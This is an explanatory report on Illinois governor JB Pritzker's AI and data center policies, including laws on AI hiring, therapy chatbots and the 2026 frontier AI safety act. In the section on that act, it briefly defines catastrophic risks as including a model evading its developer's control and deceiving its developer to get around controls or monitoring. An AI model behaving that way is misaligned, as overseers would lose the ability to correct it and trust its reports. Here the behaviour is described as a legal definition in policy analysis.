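# JB Pritzker on AI regulation in Illinois and federal preemption

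## Who is JB Pritzker, and how has he promoted the technology industry?

Jay Robert "JB" Pritzker, a Democrat, has been governor of Illinois since January 2019. He has signed state laws on artificial intelligence in hiring and therapy, digital imitations of real people, and AI-generated abuse imagery. In July 2026 he signed the first US state law to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers. His office called President Donald Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws unlawful, and Pritzker has since asked Congress for national rules. Over the same years he tried to attract the industry these laws regulate by offering tax breaks for data centers, which house the computers that run AI systems, and public money for quantum computing. In 2026 he began opposing the data center tax breaks.

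### From investor to governor

Pritzker, born in 1965, belongs to the family behind the Hyatt hotel chain. He trained as a lawyer but made his career as an investor. In the 1990s he started New World Ventures, a venture capital firm that bought stakes in young technology companies, and he later ran the Pritzker Group with his brother Tony. In 2012 he founded 1871, a nonprofit center in Chicago's Merchandise Mart where startup founders find desks, mentors and investors. The name refers to the year of the Great Chicago Fire and the rebuilding that followed.

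Pritzker was elected governor in November 2018, defeating the Republican incumbent, Bruce Rauner. He defeated Darren Bailey, a Republican state senator, in 2022 and beat him again on 3 November 2026. He is the first Illinois governor to win a third term since Jim Thompson in 1982, as Szalinski and Moore (2026) reported in *Pritzker wins 3rd term as presidential speculation builds*, and the first Democrat ever to do so, according to Kaufmann (2026) in *JB Pritzker wins historic third term as Illinois governor*. There is growing speculation that he will run for president in 2028.

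### What an Illinois governor can do about AI

Members of the Illinois General Assembly write and pass bills, and the governor then has 60 days to sign each one, veto it, or send it back with proposed changes. Three-fifths of each chamber can override a veto, and Democrats have held more than that share of both chambers throughout Pritzker's tenure. The attorney general, whom voters elect separately, enforces many of the AI laws. A signature is therefore fairly weak evidence of Pritzker's own views, since he may sign a bill mainly because his party wants it. His speeches and letters are better evidence, and statements from his office fall in between.

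Pritzker has more freedom with the executive branch. He proposes a budget each February and can direct state agencies, by executive order or by instruction, within existing law.

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, normally through an act of Congress. The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal statutes the supreme law of the land and binds state judges to them, so Congress can override state rules on the same subject when it legislates within its powers. Congress can do this explicitly, but courts also find preemption where nobody could obey both laws at once, or where Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left no room for state law.

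An executive order is the president's instruction to federal agencies. The president cannot enact statutes, so an order ordinarily cannot displace state law by itself. But it can direct agencies to act against state laws by suing under existing federal statutes or by writing regulations where Congress has given them that power.

### Tax breaks, a quantum campus and nuclear power

Pritzker's main help to the computing industry was a bipartisan law giving tax incentives to data centers, which he signed in his first year in office. In October 2019 he called data centers "as critical a part of our infrastructure as our roads, trains and schools". The Daily Herald's *Data centers emerging as key issue in Illinois governor's race* quoted the remark in August 2026.

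The program mainly exempts companies from state and local sales taxes on data center equipment and building materials for up to 20 years. To qualify, a company applies to the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity and signs an agreement. The department's *Data Center Investment Program 2025 Annual Report* describes the terms. For a new site, the company must invest at least $250 million within five years and create at least 20 permanent jobs that pay at least 120 percent of the county's average wage. Its contractors must work under a project labor agreement, a contract with construction unions that covers the whole site. Within two years of opening, the data center must be carbon neutral or meet a green building standard. The agreement also sets out what the company must repay if it misses its targets.

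By the end of 2025 the department had approved 34 projects. The companies had pledged $10.67 billion and 731 permanent jobs, and the department estimated their tax savings at $666.6 million, or about $912,000 per permanent job. That ratio excludes construction work, where the unions see their gain. The savings estimate is also rough, because the department simply took 6.25 percent of each pledge, which leaves out local taxes and any equipment that companies replace later in the 20 years. The totals also don't show how many of the projects would have come to Illinois without the tax break.

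The department had earlier reported $983.2 million in tax benefits through 2024, a larger sum for a shorter period. Szalinski (2026) noted in *Here are the Illinois data centers on track for more than $650M* that much of the gap comes from one data center in DeKalb and may reflect an error in the older report. Roy (2026), in *Illinois joins Ohio in ordering pause on data center tax credits*, put total investment at more than $15 billion, but the department's lower figure comes with a list of projects.

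Pritzker continued to court technology companies for years. He celebrated the opening of Meta's data center in DeKalb in November 2023. A year later, at a groundbreaking in Aurora for the data center company CyrusOne, he described electricity in Illinois as "readily available and reliable".

Pritzker has also committed large sums of state money to quantum computing, a technology separate from AI that uses the physics of very small particles to work on certain problems ordinary computers handle badly. In July 2024 the state awarded the company PsiQuantum a $92 million tax incentive, part of a package the governor's office valued at $200 million, Meisel and Adams (2024) reported in *Capitol Briefs*. PsiQuantum is the anchor tenant of a quantum campus on a former steelworks site on Chicago's South Side, which the state has backed with $700 million. In August 2024 the commerce department published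 a five-year plan that listed six industries for priority support, including quantum computing but not AI.

The third piece is electricity. On 18 February 2026 Pritzker issued an order to speed up new nuclear power, a month after he signed an energy law that lifted the state's moratorium on large new reactors. Eleven reactors already produce 53 percent of the electricity generated in Illinois. The order, *Executive Order 2026-01* (State of Illinois, 2026), gives two state energy agencies 60 days to ask potential developers about sites, costs, financing and timelines. One of those agencies must then ask which communities would host a plant. A working group of agencies has 120 days from the first inquiry to report on what it would take to add at least two gigawatts, with construction to begin by 2033.

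The order does not approve any reactor or spend any money. Its operative verb is "request", and a closing clause leaves every agency's statutory powers unchanged. It cites fast-growing demand for power but does not mention data centers.

### The turn against the incentives

Pritzker made that connection himself in his budget address the same day. He proposed a two-year pause on new data center tax credits, according to the remarks published in the State of Illinois' *Gov. Pritzker Proposes Eighth Balanced Budget* (2026). He also wanted PJM, the company that runs the grid in northern Illinois and all or part of a dozen other states, to make data center developers pay for the generating capacity they need, so that they would not raise other customers' rates.

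The legislature passed no pause and set no new electricity rates for data centers, the two things Pritzker could ask of it. It also let the POWER Act, environmental groups' main proposal, die at the end of May. The bill would have made data centers supply and pay for their own renewable energy, report their water use and sign benefit agreements with host towns. Some legislators had written to Pritzker in support of a pause, but House Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch said of the pause's support among House Democrats that "not only did it struggle, it wasn't even close", according to Capitol News Illinois' *Pritzker to suspend tax breaks for data centers, urging more discussion*. Advocates of the POWER Act also blamed Pritzker for a lack of engagement.

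On 5 June Pritzker, acting alone, told the commerce department to stop processing new agreements for data center tax breaks from 1 July. "We can't let them cause our utility bills to go up," he said of data centers in a video that day. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers replied that "No governor is a king", which Miller (2026) quoted in the headline of *Pritzker unilaterally pauses data center tax break agreements*. The pause is narrower than this reply suggests, because the 2019 program remains in law and the state honors every agreement signed before July. Pritzker overstated what he had done when he said in August that "We've taken away the data center tax credits that existed".

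The pause came with a framework for legislation to make data centers "pay their fair share". Its central idea is a separate rate class for data centers. Utilities charge households, businesses and factories under different schedules, and a separate schedule for data centers would let regulators charge them for the power plants and lines built to serve them. Under the framework, data centers that do not supply their own clean energy could temporarily lose power during electricity shortages. The framework would also ban nondisclosure agreements between data center companies and local governments.

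### Jobs and investment against electricity bills

Illinois had 222 data centers in early 2026, the fourth most of any state. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Capitol News Illinois that the state could lose that rank to states with friendlier policies. The construction unions, usually Pritzker's allies, said in June that the pause would neither cut electricity bills nor help the grid or clean energy. They argued that companies will build the same data centers in Indiana, Kentucky or Ohio, on the same grid, without Illinois workers. The Illinois AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, said it would withhold its endorsements for November.

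The point about the shared grid is a good one because demand in Ohio can raise capacity prices in Chicago, so a tax pause in Illinois gives households little protection by itself. The statement is less convincing as a forecast of where the investment would go, since Ohio's Republican governor had paused his state's data center tax breaks two days before Pritzker did.

Ratepayers' advocates point to rising electricity bills. Actual and expected demand from data centers added $13 billion to costs across the PJM grid in its last two capacity auctions, in which the grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available. Gil Quiniones, chief executive of ComEd, the utility that serves northern Illinois, said rising supply costs had added an average of $12 a month to household bills over four years. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, projected that data centers could cost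 Illinois a further $37 billion over 25 years. Pritzker's framework repeats that figure but describes the period only as "in coming years".

ComEd has nearly 100 requests from data centers for a total of more than 30,000 megawatts, though its customers' combined demand has never reached 24,000. Developers will surely drop some of these plans. But local governments approved more than 4,500 megawatts in 2026 alone, often with little public input, according to Prairie Rivers Network's *The Illinois Legislature Chooses Data Centers Over You* (2026). The two gigawatts of nuclear power that Pritzker wants would cover less than half of that. Some towns have rejected data centers. The city council of Naperville, a Chicago suburb, voted one down in January after residents objected to the likely water and energy costs.

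### The 2026 campaign and the stalled bill

Bailey tried to use the incentives against Pritzker. Bailey had voted against them as a state representative in 2019, but in 2021, as a senator, he joined a unanimous Senate vote to expand them. In 2026 he called for an immediate halt to the tax breaks, including those companies already had, and for data centers to pay into a relief fund for consumers. He also wanted to roll back the state's climate law so that fossil fuel plants could keep running. Neither man opposed data centers in general. Bailey said the country needed them to beat China, and Pritzker spoke of "responsible growth". Pritzker explained his own change of position by saying, "We weren't talking about AI hyperscalers back in 2019", meaning the very large sites that AI requires. Andrew Rehn of Prairie Rivers Network, a critic of the industry, agreed that 2019 was "a different world".

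Voters seemed to want the same middle course. In a spring poll, 68 percent of Illinoisans, including 62 percent of Republicans, supported regulating data centers "while still allowing them to be built". The poll probably overstates support for regulation somewhat, because the question was mildly worded and the Illinois Clean Jobs Coalition, which leads the campaign for the POWER Act, commissioned the poll.

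Over the summer, labor leaders circulated their own plan, which would restart the incentives and loosen the state's biometric privacy law in ways that favor AI developers. Pritzker said it was "not a bill" and declined to take a position. Talamonti (2026) reported in *Disagreement remains over data center legislation* that in mid-October he still expected legislation to be ready for the fall veto session, the short session after the election. The talks broke down. Miller (2026) wrote in *Bears get stadium bill, data centers avoid regulation* that energy bills in Illinois need the consent of both unions and environmental groups, and that the two sides seemed at times farther apart than ever. The legislature finished the session in early December without passing a data center law. According to *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall* (Gopal, 2026), the POWER Act has one last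 chance in the January session, before newly elected members take their seats.

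## What do the Illinois laws on particular uses of AI require?

Between 2019 and 2025, Pritzker signed a series of laws that each regulate one use of AI, such as screening job applicants or treating patients. These laws mostly apply to those who use AI for these purposes. Illinois did not regulate the companies that develop the largest models until the 2026 act. Pritzker left most of the public argument for the earlier laws to legislators and agency heads.

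### Video interviews and a task force

Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act in August 2019, and it took effect on 1 January 2020. It applies to employers that use AI to analyze video interviews they have asked applicants for Illinois-based jobs to record. Before the interview, the employer must tell applicants that it may use AI, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. If an applicant asks, the employer must delete the video within 30 days and tell everyone who received a copy to do the same.

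The act does not define AI, set a penalty or name an agency to enforce these duties. It also does not require employers to offer another kind of interview to people who refuse, so an applicant who wants the job may have little choice. Applicants who sued the video interview company HireVue in 2022 relied on the state's older biometric privacy law, which lets individuals sue for fixed damages. A 2021 amendment added a check for racial bias, under which employers that rely solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person must report to the state commerce department each year the race and ethnicity of the people they select and reject. Employers do not have to report if a person has some part in the choice.

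In August 2023 Pritzker signed House Bill 3563, which created the Generative AI and Natural Language Processing Task Force. The task force could not make rules. The legislature told it to hold public hearings and report by the end of 2024 on consumer protection, schools, public services, civil rights, employment and cybersecurity. A follow-up law in 2025 instructed the State Board of Education to write guidance on AI for schools.

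### Discrimination in employment: House Bill 3773

On 9 August 2024, Pritzker signed House Bill 3773, which amended the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's main civil rights law. The changes took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804* covers nearly every employer in the state. It applies to any employer with at least one employee in Illinois for at least 20 weeks of the current or previous year, and to state and local governments of any size. Religious organizations are exempt for staff who carry out their religious activities. The law applies to recruitment, hiring, promotion, training, discipline, dismissal and the terms of employment. It defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

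Employers may not use AI that "has the effect" of discriminating against employees on the basis of a protected class, such as race, sex, age or disability, so a worker does not have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. Employers also may not use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected class. Many American cities are segregated enough that a ZIP code can be a fair guide to someone's race. Illinois was one of the first states to ban this use expressly, according to Pearlman, Slowik and Young in *Illinois the Latest State to Enact Legislation Regulating Employers' Use of AI*. The ZIP code ban appears under the heading "Use of artificial intelligence", but its wording would also cover a manager sorting applications by hand.

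Employers must also notify employees when they use AI for any of these decisions. As a law firm's analysis on Mondaq pointed out, employers probably have to give notice if AI plays any role, because Illinois, unlike some other states, doesn't limit its law to cases where AI is a substantial factor in the decision.

The amendment relies on existing enforcement procedures. A worker has two years to file a charge with the Illinois Department of Human Rights and can later take the case to court. The department can investigate and seek civil penalties, and workers can sue for actual damages and attorney's fees, according to Taft's *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Employment Practices*, another law firm's summary.

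To see how the duties work, suppose a parcel company in Chicago buys software that scores applicants for warehouse jobs out of 100, and interviews everyone who scores at least 70. The software has learned that past employees from certain ZIP codes stayed longer, so it adds up to 15 points for an applicant's address. Two applicants each earn 62 points for experience and test results. The one who lives in a mostly white area gains 15 points and gets an interview, while the one who lives in a mostly Black area gains 2 points and never hears back. Over a year, the company interviews 60 percent of its white applicants and 30 percent of its Black applicants, and it never tells anyone about the software.

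If the ZIP code points caused that gap, the company has broken the ban on discriminatory effects, even if nobody there knew what the software was doing. It has probably broken the ZIP code ban too, though it could argue that it used ZIP codes to predict how long people would stay, not to stand in for race. The law does not define "proxy", so a court would have to decide whether a strong correlation is enough. Deleting the ZIP code field would end that dispute but might not close the gap, because commuting distance or the name of a high school can carry much of the same information.

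The company clearly violates the law by not giving notice if it also uses the software on current staff, for instance to pick supervisors. Whether it must notify outside applicants is less certain than most summaries suggest, because the law requires notice to "an employee" and its definition of that word mentions applicants for apprenticeships but not applicants for ordinary jobs. Taft nevertheless reads the law as covering job applicants. That seems the more sensible reading, since a duty to give notice about recruitment would achieve little if it left out the people being recruited.

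### The missing rules on notice

The law requires the Department of Human Rights, an agency under Pritzker, to write rules on when and how employers give notice. The department discussed a draft with interested groups in late 2025 (Workplace Privacy Report, 2025) and published a formal proposal on 15 May 2026.

The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026) would have resolved the question about applicants by requiring notice to "prospective employees" in every job posting. Employers would also have had to notify current employees and their unions once a year, and within 30 days of a new or substantially updated system. Each notice would have had to name the developer and the product, the decisions it affected, the kinds of personal data it used and a contact person. Employers would have had to keep records of their AI use for three years.

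The proposal also listed uses of AI that generally require notice, such as searching resumes for certain terms, analyzing an applicant's facial expressions in a video, targeting job advertisements, and assigning shifts that affect pay. It exempted spreadsheets and spellcheckers unless an employer used them to make the kind of inference that counts as AI.

Small businesses would have faced the same rules as large ones. The department acknowledged that the proposal covered every small business in Illinois and listed the cost as "unknown", though it did not expect the cost to be substantial. That expectation is a little optimistic, because an employer would have to find out which of its software products contain AI, then post notices in its handbook, on its premises, on its website and in its advertisements.

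The department withdrew the proposal within weeks and canceled the public hearing planned for 10 June. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) stressed that employers' duties under the law remain in force even though it is unclear what a compliant notice looks like. The department continued to accept comments, according to Kilpatrick (2026). The law's first year is ending without final rules. There also appear to be no reported decisions under it yet, which is unsurprising given how long workers have to file a charge and how long investigations take.

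For workers, one weakness of the law is that it requires no testing. Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment* noted that it does not prescribe any steps to prevent discriminatory outcomes. The rejected applicant in the invented example knows only about their own rejection. To prove a discriminatory effect, they would need figures on the other applicants, which this law does not require the company to compile or publish.

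### Digital replicas and abuse imagery

Pritzker signed three other AI bills on the same day as House Bill 3773. Two of them concern digital replicas, which are computer-generated imitations of a real person's voice or appearance.

House Bill 4762, the Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, covers contracts and took effect immediately. It responded to performers' fear that a studio could hire them for a day and then use a replica of them indefinitely. A contract term is unenforceable if it allows a replica to do work the person would otherwise have done in person, it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union agreement covering replicas. Because all three conditions must hold, a performer with a lawyer can still sign away broad rights. The act imposes no fine or other sanction beyond making the term unenforceable.

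House Bill 4875 covers replicas made without any contract. Since 1 January 2025, the state's Right of Publicity Act has prohibited people from distributing a recording or video that they know contains an unauthorized digital replica. The ban applies only if a reasonable person would mistake the replica for the real individual. The person imitated can sue for actual damages and the distributor's profits, or for $1,000 if that is more, and a court can add punitive damages for willful violations. News reporting, commentary, satire and parody are exempt. Because the law requires actual knowledge, it protects platforms that host a replica without knowing what it is.

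House Bill 4623 extended Illinois's criminal law on child sexual abuse imagery to AI-generated material from 1 January 2025. Attorney General Kwame Raoul promoted the bill, and prosecutors enforce it with felony charges. It covers AI-generated imagery of real children, and imagery of children who do not exist if it is legally obscene. The obscenity requirement reflects a 2002 decision in which the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on virtual child pornography, partly because its production harmed no real child. The First Amendment does not protect obscene material, so legislators could ban it without conflicting with that decision.

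### AI in therapy: House Bill 1806

On 1 August 2025 Pritzker signed House Bill 1806, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which both chambers had passed unanimously. It took effect the same day. Bob Morgan, a Democratic state representative, was its chief sponsor, but Pritzker's administration also helped shape it. In a release from the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR, 2025), which licenses therapists, Kyle Hillman of the state's social workers' association thanked the department for its "pivotal role in advising" on the law. The department's secretary, Mario Treto Jr., made the public case for the law, saying that patients deserved care from "real, qualified professionals".

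The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* has separate rules for licensed professionals and for everyone else. Licensed professionals, who include psychologists, social workers, counselors, and marriage and family therapists, may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it.

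The act still lets therapists use AI for scheduling, billing and routine messages that contain no therapeutic advice. They can also use it to prepare therapy notes, look for trends in anonymized data and find outside services for a client, as long as they take full responsibility for the results. If AI records or transcribes a session for these purposes, the therapist must explain the AI's purpose in writing and get the client's written consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. The act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so these limits do not apply to psychiatrists.

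The act bans everyone else from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. After a hearing, the department can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm done. The act does not give patients a right to sue.

### Which chatbots does the therapy law cover?

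Accounts of the law's scope differ. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois along with Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A CNN story carried by KVIA raised the possibility that the law also covers meditation and journaling apps. When reporters asked Treto whether any chatbot that called itself a therapist would face penalties, he declined to discuss examples and said he would look at "the letter of the law", according to the Daily Herald.

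The law defines therapy as "services provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". Under that wording, an app sold as an AI therapist clearly fits, even if the company discloses that the therapist is a machine. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT probably does not fit, even when a user asks it about depression, because the company provides it for many purposes. That would change if the company advertised it as a treatment.

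The confusion comes partly from another definition in the act. "Therapeutic communication" includes offering emotional support or empathy to someone in distress, which chatbots often do. But the definition covers only clinical or professional settings, and the only ban that uses it applies to licensed professionals. The act does not prohibit a general chatbot from comforting someone or forbid Illinois residents to use one.

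Meditation and journaling apps can rely on an exception for self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy". The exception would be harder to claim for an app that promised to treat anxiety. The most difficult case is a platform where a user creates a character that calls itself a licensed psychologist, because the act does not specify whether the platform or the user is the one offering therapy. No court seems to have interpreted any of these provisions.

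### Enforcement and access to care

The department investigates complaints case by case. No fine under the act seems to have become public, but the law has already changed what companies offer. The company behind the AI therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois and urged them to email their legislators, complaining of "misguided legislation" that banned such apps "while leaving unregulated chatbots it intended to regulate free to cause harm", as Fortune (2025) reported. Another app, Earkick, stayed available but stopped describing its chatbot in therapeutic terms.

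Ash's complaint is self-interested but largely right about the law's text. The law removes products designed for mental health, but people can still take the same problems to a general chatbot, which may have been tested less for this purpose. Popular Science's *Illinois' ban on AI therapy won't stop people from asking chatbots* made the same point in its headline. People who cannot afford a therapist or face a long wait for one are the most likely to turn to a general chatbot.

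How much care they lose depends on whether the specialized apps work. Slingshot, which makes Ash, studied about 300 users with researchers from New York University and reported less anxiety, depression and loneliness, according to ClearHealthCosts (2026). The study had no comparison group, so some of these users might have improved without the app. A 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, is better evidence. The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults to use the chatbot or wait, and depression symptoms fell by about half on average among those who used it. But Dartmouth's staff monitored the conversations and could step in, which an ordinary commercial app may not offer. The Illinois act's most serious flaw is probably that it makes no exception for products shown to work in trials.

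Supporters reply that bad therapy is worse than delayed therapy. Morgan said chatbots were giving "dangerous, non-clinical advice when people are in a time of great need". In a statement from Illinois House Democrats (2025), Barbara Hernandez, a Democratic state representative, compared chatbots to someone who diagnoses stomach pain while pretending to have medical training. Linda Michaels, a Chicago psychologist who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network, told MindSite News that the rules would help ensure "that people needing therapy actually get therapy" (*AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois*, 2025).

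These are good reasons to keep untested products from posing as clinicians. But they don't address where someone without a therapist should go instead, and the act provides no money for care. Therapists also have a financial interest in the ban. The state's announcement, IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), listed protecting the jobs of behavioral health providers among the law's benefits.

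Other states regulate chatbots but keep them available. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and protects users' data, while New York requires chatbots to detect signs of self-harm and direct users to crisis help (Quartz, 2026). New York's law does more to regulate the general chatbots that Illinois leaves alone, but less to stop companies from selling untested products as therapy.

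### Instructors at community colleges

House Bill 1859, which Pritzker also signed in August 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its sponsor, state representative Abdelnasser Rashid, had co-chaired the generative AI task force. The law requires community colleges, but not universities, to have a qualified person teach each course, and forbids them to replace that person with AI as the sole source of instruction. Instructors may still use AI. The law has no penalty, so compliance depends mainly on the colleges' boards and the state board that oversees them.

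## What does Illinois now require of the largest AI developers?

On 6 July 2026 Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act covers only very large harms from the most powerful AI models. The biggest developers of these models must publish a plan for preventing such harms, report serious incidents to the state and, from 2028, hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow the plan. They do not need the state's permission to release a model.

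### Which models and companies the act covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers of frontier models. These are general-purpose AI models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning.

The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because the threshold is based on the company's revenue, the act can cover a model that has not yet earned any revenue. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) incorrectly applied the $500 million figure to the models themselves.

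The harms in question are catastrophic risks. The act defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
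- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Harm from information that is already public elsewhere does not count, and neither does a fall in a company's share price.

The enacted text sets the property threshold at $1 billion. Dougherty's report for Capitol News Illinois mistakenly put it at $1 million, which would have made a fairly ordinary online theft by an AI agent a catastrophe under the law.

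### Two start dates

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only the framework and audit duties start in 2028. Dougherty also got the effective date wrong, giving it as 1 January 2028. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that legislators moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028 while amending the bill, which may explain the mistake.

From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The statement lists the developer's contacts and main owners, including anyone who holds 5 percent or more of the developer if it is a private company. Large frontier developers also share the agency's costs of running the program.

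The whistleblower rules start on the same day. The law firm summary *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) lists only these two duties as starting in 2027. But the provisions on incident reports and transparency reports contain no later date, so those duties appear to start then too.

### The framework and the reports

Each large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it approaches ten subjects. The subjects include the thresholds it uses to decide that a model could be dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, and the steps it takes to keep unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from being stolen. The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally.

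The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards in its framework, but it must then follow it. It must review the framework every year, and may weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

When a company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. These summaries are exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

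All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury, and the same is true of loss of control over a model. Only one category requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. From 2029, the agency must report on the incidents to the legislature and the governor each year, without naming companies.

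The act also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state, federal authorities or their own superiors about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports every quarter with directors, except any director accused in the report. For other employees, the act amends the state's general whistleblower law to bar retaliation for reporting violations in good faith.

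### How the independent audit works

A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The company selects and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety.

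The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, though the company may require the materials to stay on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It may redact trade secrets and details that bear on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must generally explain the nature of each redaction and the reason for it.

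The audit covers the act's section on the framework, the transparency reports and truthful statements about risk, but not the sections on incident reports and whistleblowers. The act also does not clearly entitle the state to the full report, because the agency and the attorney general receive a redacted copy and can request access only "with redactions".

### Penalties

Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. They apply to large frontier developers that fail to publish a required document, report an incident, arrange an audit or follow their own framework, or that make materially false statements about risk. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, so these companies may well worry more about publicity.

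Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention these developers. The emergency agency can separately charge a company $1,000 for each day it operates without a disclosure statement. People harmed by an AI model cannot sue under the act, but they keep their rights under other laws.

### Comparison with California and New York

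Most of this text follows California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which the governors of those states signed in late 2025. All three laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds and require large developers to publish a framework. The main differences are these:

| | Illinois | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent audit | Yes, from 2028 | No | No |
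| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, with monthly updates | Yes | No |
| Bar on local rules | Yes | Yes | Not addressed |

Accounts of the New York law conflict, probably because the legislature overhauled it in 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* lists a threshold of 100 deaths or injuries, while Davis Wright Tremaine describes a definition of catastrophic risk nearly identical to Illinois's. Dougherty reported that New York requires one independent audit, when a developer first becomes large enough. Davis Wright Tremaine, working from the amended law, found no audit requirement in either state, as did Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

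Other governments are considering the idea. According to DLA Piper (2026), Virginia has told its officials to study a system of independent verification, and a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would have the federal government license the organizations that audit large developers.

Each of the three laws lets a developer comply by following equivalent federal rules that the state has approved for that purpose. Only Illinois also requires that the federal rules mandate independent audits at least as strict as its own.

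One clause of the act reserves the regulation of "artificial intelligence frontier models" to the state. Chicago could not demand its own safety framework from OpenAI, but this clause would not stop it from restricting how landlords or city departments use AI. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the act too broadly, as prohibiting Illinois cities from regulating AI.

### Do three states make a national standard?

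Supporters argue that the three laws together work as a national standard without action by Congress. California, New York and Illinois have about 20 percent of the US population, but legislators estimate that they make up roughly 40 percent of the country's AI market. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, and one safety plan that satisfies all three states is simpler than a separate plan for each. Once the company publishes that plan, customers in any state can read it.

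The 40 percent figure came without a published method, but the argument depends little on it, because few large developers could give up even the California market. Lawyers who advise these companies have accepted the conclusion. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework".

The audit Illinois requires will in effect examine a company's practices for the whole country, because those practices are largely the same everywhere, and so the strictest state sets the standard. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, objected to that. In *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'* (Reed, 2026), he called the rest of the act "defensible" and said the group had expected Illinois to adopt California's version, which was gaining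 acceptance as the standard. He also complained that the major AI companies were essentially regulating themselves, which is a fair description in that they write their own frameworks under the law, though the audit makes it less true.

### Votes and supporters

The Senate passed the bill on 21 May with only five votes against, all from Republicans. The House passed it unanimously on 27 May, and Pritzker announced the same day that he would sign it, according to *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026). Two Democrats, Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, sponsored the bill. The state's emergency management agency, which answers to Pritzker, asked for some of the late amendments, as did Senate Republicans, Anthropic and the advocacy group Secure AI.

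At the signing, Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation. He said they had not done so because many were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". He called the act the "most protective in the nation", which is true of its audit requirement but would be an exaggeration for most of its other provisions.

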